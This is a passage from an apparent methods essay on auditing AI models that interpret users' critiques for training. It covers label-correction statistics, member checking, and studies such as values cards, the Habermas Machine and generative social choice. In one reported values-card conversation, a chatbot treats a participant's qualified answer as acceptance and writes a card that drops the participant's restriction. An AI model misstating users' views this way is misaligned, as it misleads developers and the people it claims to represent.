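For the polite group, the standard formula needs almost three times as many labels as ignoring the interpreter. Even ordinary prediction-powered inference does slightly worse than human labels alone. Only PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed in both groups.

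Comparing the groups takes more labels because both estimates are uncertain. To measure the gap to within 5 points, an auditor would need about 400 labels from each group with PPI++, 630 with human labels alone, or 1,260 with the standard formula. With 100 labels from each group, even PPI++ has a margin of about 10 points, nearly as large as the false gap. An auditor therefore realistically needs at least a few hundred labels per group.

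The standard formula does have one advantage. An auditor can reuse known error rates on later critiques even if approval has risen or fallen. This works only if the interpreter still makes each kind of error at the same rate, which is risky to assume during training.

#### Why the labels must be random within each group

Suppose the auditor's readers skip the confusing messages from the polite group. Among the clear messages that remain, the interpreter might misclassify only 5% of non-approvals. The standard formula would then estimate approval at 48%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 41%. If the readers instead labelled only the critiques that the interpreter classified as approval, the sample would contain none of the approvals it missed.

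A single random sample of all users isn't enough if one group is small. If the polite group wrote 5% of the critiques, a sample of 400 would include about 20 of theirs. Around 14 of those would be non-approvals, and the interpreter would misread three or four, too few to estimate an error rate. The auditor should draw a separate random sample from each group.

Random doesn't have to mean that every critique has the same chance of selection. Design-based supervised learning, which *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced, lets an auditor choose difficult critiques more often, as long as every critique has a known chance of selection above zero. In its simplest form, it replaces each of the interpreter's labels ŷ with

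ỹ = ŷ + (S / π) · (y − ŷ)

where y is the human label, π is the chance of selection, and S is 1 if a person labelled the critique and 0 if not. Suppose that the interpreter reads ten complaints as approval, giving each a 1, and people label one in ten. The labelled complaint becomes 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9, the other nine remain 1, and the total is 0, the correct number of approvals.

### What correction can't repair

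These methods can remove an interpreter's bias, but they still need many human labels. Baumann and colleagues found that adding 100 human labels to a model's labels without correction still produced false differences in at least 30% of cases where no difference existed. Using only the 100 human labels lowered this to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false differences, but their rate of missing real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone had the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

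The savings from PPI++ depend on how good the interpreter is and on choosing λ well, so this result need not contradict them. In the polite group, giving the interpreter full weight makes the estimate less precise than using human labels alone, and the same may have happened in some of the 37 tasks.

Correction also works only for averages. The −9 in the example means nothing as a score for one critique, and nine of the ten complaints still have the wrong label. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* acknowledges that its method doesn't suit tasks that need a correct label for each text, or a population that changes. Training on critiques can involve both. An auditor can use the corrected averages to find out that the interpreter favours polite users, but the developer then has to fix the interpreter or stop using it on those users' messages.

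Finally, all these corrections rely on the human labels being correct. If the auditor's readers mistook 10% of the polite group's non-approvals for approval, the corrected estimate would settle at 35.7%, no matter how many critiques they labelled.

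## Asking the authors whether they were understood

Human readers can misread a critique too, so an auditor also needs an author check, which means asking the critique's author whether the interpreter's reading is right.

### Why readers can't replace the author

The person who wrote a critique can often clear up its meaning in a few words. Adding more readers doesn't solve the problem, because they are all guessing at what somebody else meant.

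In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how well people and language models can identify the emotions in someone else's writing. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload a total of 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions each one expressed. Other people and five language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement between the users' own labels and the majority votes of the people and of the models ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion.

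The models did better than the people, with an average F1 score of 0.40. Readers who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32, and readers who differed on at least two of these scored 0.28. The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions the authors had marked. When they named an emotion, they were right about as often as the human readers. The models also tended to agree with one another more than the people did, so a consensus among models would have looked more reliable than it was.

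Critiques are probably easier to interpret than these posts. "The dose limit is missing" is less ambiguous than a post that might express any of 27 emotions. The models also date from 2024, and some of the posts were up to a year old, so their authors may have misremembered what they felt. But an auditor can't measure this kind of gap with outside readers alone, however many there are.

### Member checking

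Researchers who interview people also have to interpret what they are told. One way to catch mistakes is member checking, in which they return transcripts or draft findings to the interviewees for correction. *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking* describes several forms, from verifying a transcript to refining the interpretation in a further conversation. In 1985 the methodologists Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba called member checking the "most crucial technique for establishing credibility". *The dual meaning of trustworthiness*, which quotes them, reports that there is still no consensus about how effective or important it is.

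According to *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research*, careless member checking can make findings less valid. Participants often can't tell whether findings are accurate once a researcher has combined many interviews and removed the context. Some also ask for changes that replace what they said with a new perspective. *Member checking* criticises published studies that only list the technique among their methods, and proposes a more thorough version.

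The benefits can also be small. Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe (2009), in *Interviewee Transcript Review*, tracked changes to transcripts of 51 interviews about the Canadian health system and found that having interviewees review them added little to their accuracy. That result is weaker evidence about interpretation, since someone can confirm every word of a transcript and still reject the researcher's conclusion.

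Developers should run the author check before merging critiques, which avoids one of these difficulties. Each author then reads an interpretation of a single message, which they may have written minutes before. Once a model has merged 200 complaints into a four-line rubric, the person who asked for the dose limit may no longer recognise anything in it. The author should have the final say about what the critique meant, but the developer can still decide not to train on it. If the author thinks of a new complaint during the check, the auditor should record it as a separate critique.

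### When a model restates people's views

Several projects have had language models restate people's opinions and then asked people to judge the results. They mostly measured whether people liked the results or felt represented by them, which isn't the same as measuring whether the model had understood people's opinions.

#### Values cards

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman recruited 500 people to represent the US population. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion, and told a chatbot what a good response should consider. The chatbot, which used GPT-4, asked about the participant's experiences and wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. Participants could ask for changes to the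 card.

They then read invented stories about people who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether those people had become wiser. The researchers used these judgments to link the cards into a "moral graph", which they hope developers will use for training. They call the whole method moral graph elicitation.

Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. They asked participants, "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?", so a yes covers other people's values as well as the participant's own card. A yes also doesn't show that the chatbot was accurate, because people can enjoy a thoughtful conversation and still accept a card that misses part of what they said.

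Another result raises the same doubt. To avoid duplicates, the system sometimes showed a participant a card from someone else's conversation, if a model had judged that the two people held the same value. In a later survey, 95% of participants felt that their deduplicated card represented them well. The values may have been the same, but without a mismatched card for comparison, we can't tell whether participants would have rejected one that didn't fit.

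In one published conversation, the chatbot treated a qualified answer as acceptance. A participant who opposed abortion on religious grounds received a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users, although the project was meant to produce a shared target for training. The participant refused again. The chatbot then asked only about the participant's own use of ChatGPT. The participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting the value.

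The card in the transcript omits that restriction. A developer might have good reasons not to train a model to support only one faith, but the card still misstates the scope of what this person wanted. The researchers present the conversation as a success because the chatbot got past religious slogans to an underlying value.

#### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements a divided group might endorse. Groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion in private. The system drafted group statements, the group ranked them, and everyone wrote a critique of the winner. The system then used the critiques to write revised statements, which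 the group also ranked.

Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured it only because it came last, after they had put more work in, so the researchers ran a control with 245 new participants. These participants wrote critiques, then ranked statements the system generated with access to the critiques above statements it generated without them. This is good evidence that the critiques improved the statements, but no participant said whether the system had understood their critique.

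To find out how minority critiques fared, the researchers used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the question. They then estimated the weight w in

statement = w · (minority opinion) + (1 − w) · (majority opinion)

On average, the minority made up 29% of a group. Its weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. If the majority is at +1 and the minority at −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28. The critiques therefore seem to have given the minority slightly more influence than its size alone would.

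However, w measures only how far a statement leans. A statement could move towards the minority and still leave out the reason a dissenter gave. The measure is also rough, since people's positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the question.

#### Generative social choice

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) tried to represent a range of views instead of finding one compromise. The researchers asked 100 US residents to write about abortion policy, and GPT-4o distilled the answers into five statements. Another 100 people rated the statements. The researchers then matched 20 of these people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When GPT-4o wrote five statements in a single step, the figure was 78.

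The original 100 participants never saw the five statements, so while the result suggests that the statements suited the American public, it doesn't show that the model understood anyone whose answers it read. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the model's statements alongside ones they wrote themselves. The model's set shouldn't be adopted if a participant's statement would better represent a large enough group.

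Another of their tests is closer to an author check because it compares the model's predictions with the participants' own ratings. The original participants had also rated five ready-made statements. GPT-4o read each person's written answers and four of their ratings, then predicted the fifth. On a seven-point scale, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. However, the model may have relied more on the four ratings than on the written answers.

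*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) proves that a similar method still gives roughly proportional representation if the model misjudges each person's rating by up to β points. The guarantee weakens as β grows, and finding β for a particular model requires asking people. The researchers tested the method on existing drug reviews and an existing online deliberation, so a model had to estimate how satisfied the writers would have been.

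### Objections to asking the author

Many critiques are anonymous, so an auditor can't write to their authors later. A system can instead show users its interpretation right after they complain and ask whether it is right. It is too late to do this for old conversation logs. For those, an auditor could recruit a panel of users, have outside readers label the panel's critiques, and compare the labels with what the panel's members say they meant. The resulting error rates could then be used to correct readers' labels for the anonymous critiques. This works only if the panel writes like ordinary users, and people in a study may be more careful or polite.

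Authors also may not reply, as often happens with member checking. In *Digital Health Needs of Women With Postpartum Depression*, 7 of 31 participants chose to review their transcripts. In *Co-developing a Mental Health and Wellbeing Chatbot With and for Young People*, 2 of 15 interviewees asked for a copy. *A snapshot on a journey from frustration to readiness* asked eight people whether it had interpreted their quotations correctly. Five said yes and three didn't respond.

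The missing replies matter because a user who gave up in disgust is probably less likely to answer than a satisfied one. Suppose an auditor contacts a random sample of 400 authors, 200 reply, and 150 of those confirm the reading. Among all 400, the share of correct readings could be from 37.5%, if the interpreter misread everyone who didn't reply, to 87.5%, if it misread none of them. Sending more invitations won't narrow this range unless a larger share of people reply.

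Seeing a restatement can also change what people think. After 66.6% of the Habermas Machine's rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion. Groups that only read one another's opinions didn't move closer together, so the statements probably had some influence. *OpenAI x DFT*, the moral graph team's earlier report, found that 71% of participants said the process had clarified their thinking.

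*Because my brain isn't as active as it should be*, a study of people with a progressive brain condition, warns that over time participants may misremember their original account or change their views.

An auditor can reduce both problems by asking soon and having authors state their main point in their own words before they see any reading. If an author then prefers the interpreter's version to their own, that version may express what they meant better, or seeing it may have changed their mind. The auditor should count these cases separately from readings that matched the author's statement from the start.

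The most serious objection is that people tend to accept a fluent restatement. In Wu's experiment, most participants didn't notice when the researcher presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Good writing can also win approval for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside raters found them clearer and more informative. But the ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority's view. If an author is only asked a yes-or-no question, a yes could mean that they recognise their view, are being polite or like the prose, so they also need some equally fluent readings to reject.

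### A stricter check

A three-way identification check would provide those alternatives. The check is only a proposal, and the results below are invented to show how it would work.

1. The auditor draws a random sample of critiques and shows each author the original request, the output and their own critique.
2. The author writes down the main point and says whether it should affect answers to other users.
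3. The author sees three readings in random order and picks the one closest to what they meant.
4. The author says whether anything in that reading is wrong or missing.

For the leaflet critique, the three readings might be:

| Source | Reading |
|---|---|
| The interpreter's reading | The missing dose limit is a serious fault. This user also needs large print for their mother. |
| A near miss | The missing dose limit is a serious fault. Leaflet summaries should also use large print. |
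| The interpreter's reading of another user's critique of the same summary | The storage advice is repeated. This user also wants a shorter summary with simpler words. |

All three readings should be similar in length and style, or authors could pick the best-written one. A person should confirm that the near miss changes the meaning. The other user's critique has to make a different complaint about the same output, because a critique of another output would be recognizable by its topic.

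Suppose that 200 authors take part and 150 of them, or 75%, pick the interpreter's reading. The 95% confidence interval is about 69% to 81%. If everyone had guessed, about 67 would have picked it, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 1/3 × 2/3), or 6.7. The result is more than 12 standard deviations above chance, so the readings clearly preserve some of what the authors meant.

Beating chance is a low standard, though, and some of the 150 may have been lucky. If a share k of authors recognised their reading and the rest guessed among all three, then

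k + (1 − k) / 3 = 0.75

and k is 62.5%. In that case, the 50 wrong picks should split evenly, with about 25 near misses and 25 readings of somebody else's critique. Suppose that the actual split is 42 and 8. Most authors who chose wrongly could then tell their own critique from a stranger's, but not the interpreter's version from a slightly altered one.

This lowers the estimate of k. Eight authors picked a stranger's reading, which suggests that about 24 guessed among all three. Eight of those 24 would have been right by luck, and another eight would have picked the near miss. The other 34 near misses suggest that 68 authors guessed between the two similar readings, and 34 of them would also have been right. That leaves 108 authors, or 54%, who recognised the interpreter's reading.

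The wrong picks are more useful if the auditor varies what the near miss changes. Here, each group of 40 authors sees a near miss that contains one of the five kinds of misreading.

| What the near miss changes | Picked the interpreter's reading | Picked the near miss | Picked the stranger's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction (praise or blame) | 37 | 1 | 2 |
| Strength | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| Content | 34 | 5 | 1 |
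| Scope | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| Attribution (whose view it is) | 32 | 6 | 2 |

This interpreter tells praise from blame well, but the authors' responses give no evidence that it gets scope right, since a split of 21 to 18 could easily arise by chance. The authors may not have thought about scope, or the interpreter may have misjudged it about half the time. The authors' answers from step 2 can help distinguish these explanations. If most of the 21 said that their request was only for themselves, and the interpreter turned it into a general rule, the interpreter is overgeneralising. With only 40 authors in each group, the auditor should confirm such a pattern with a larger sample before changing the interpreter.

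The auditor should also check which users picked the stranger's readings. Eight such picks spread across all users may be carelessness, but eight from speakers of one language would suggest that the interpreter interprets their critiques very poorly.

An author can also pick a reading because the alternatives are worse, which Step 4 is meant to catch. For example, an author who complained about the dose limit might pick "be more complete" over "be shorter", although neither mentions the dose limit.

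### Showing the author the consequences

An author may approve a reading without realising what a model will do with it. Participants in the moral graph project judged only the process and hadn't used a model trained on the graph. *OpenAI x DFT* expects satisfaction to fall once the graph has real consequences and describes a plan to show people answers generated from their cards.

The identification check could include a similar step. After choosing a reading, the author sees two new summaries of the leaflet, in random order and without labels. Both are revisions of the original summary by the same model, but only one revision used the interpreter's reading. Like the control for the Habermas Machine, this prevents the author from preferring a summary merely because a model revised it. The author also needs the leaflet to check whether the dose limit is correct.

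| Picks the interpreter's reading | Prefers the summary that used it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The interpreter understood the critique, and the revision followed it |
| Yes | No | The revision lost the meaning, or the author dislikes the result of their own request |
| No | Yes | The summary improved for some other reason |
| No | No | The interpreter probably misread the critique |

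A survey about only the new summaries would count every author who preferred the informed one as a success, including those who had rejected the interpreter's reading.

A revised answer for the same user can't reveal that the critique was interpreted too broadly, because large print is right for this user's mother. The auditor should therefore also show the author two answers to a different user who asked for an ordinary leaflet summary, one in large print and one in normal print, and ask which the critique was meant to produce. An author who accepted "leaflet summaries should use large print" without much thought may object when they see it applied to everyone.

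Revisions are easy to produce, but they show only how a model responds to a reading in its prompt. To find out what the policy learns, the auditor has to compare its answers before and after training. One critique will hardly change a policy, so this comparison has to cover a whole batch of critiques, and authors can judge only whether the overall change fits what they asked for. The auditor should show authors the revisions and the policy's answers only after they have chosen a reading, since these outputs may give them new ideas about what to want.
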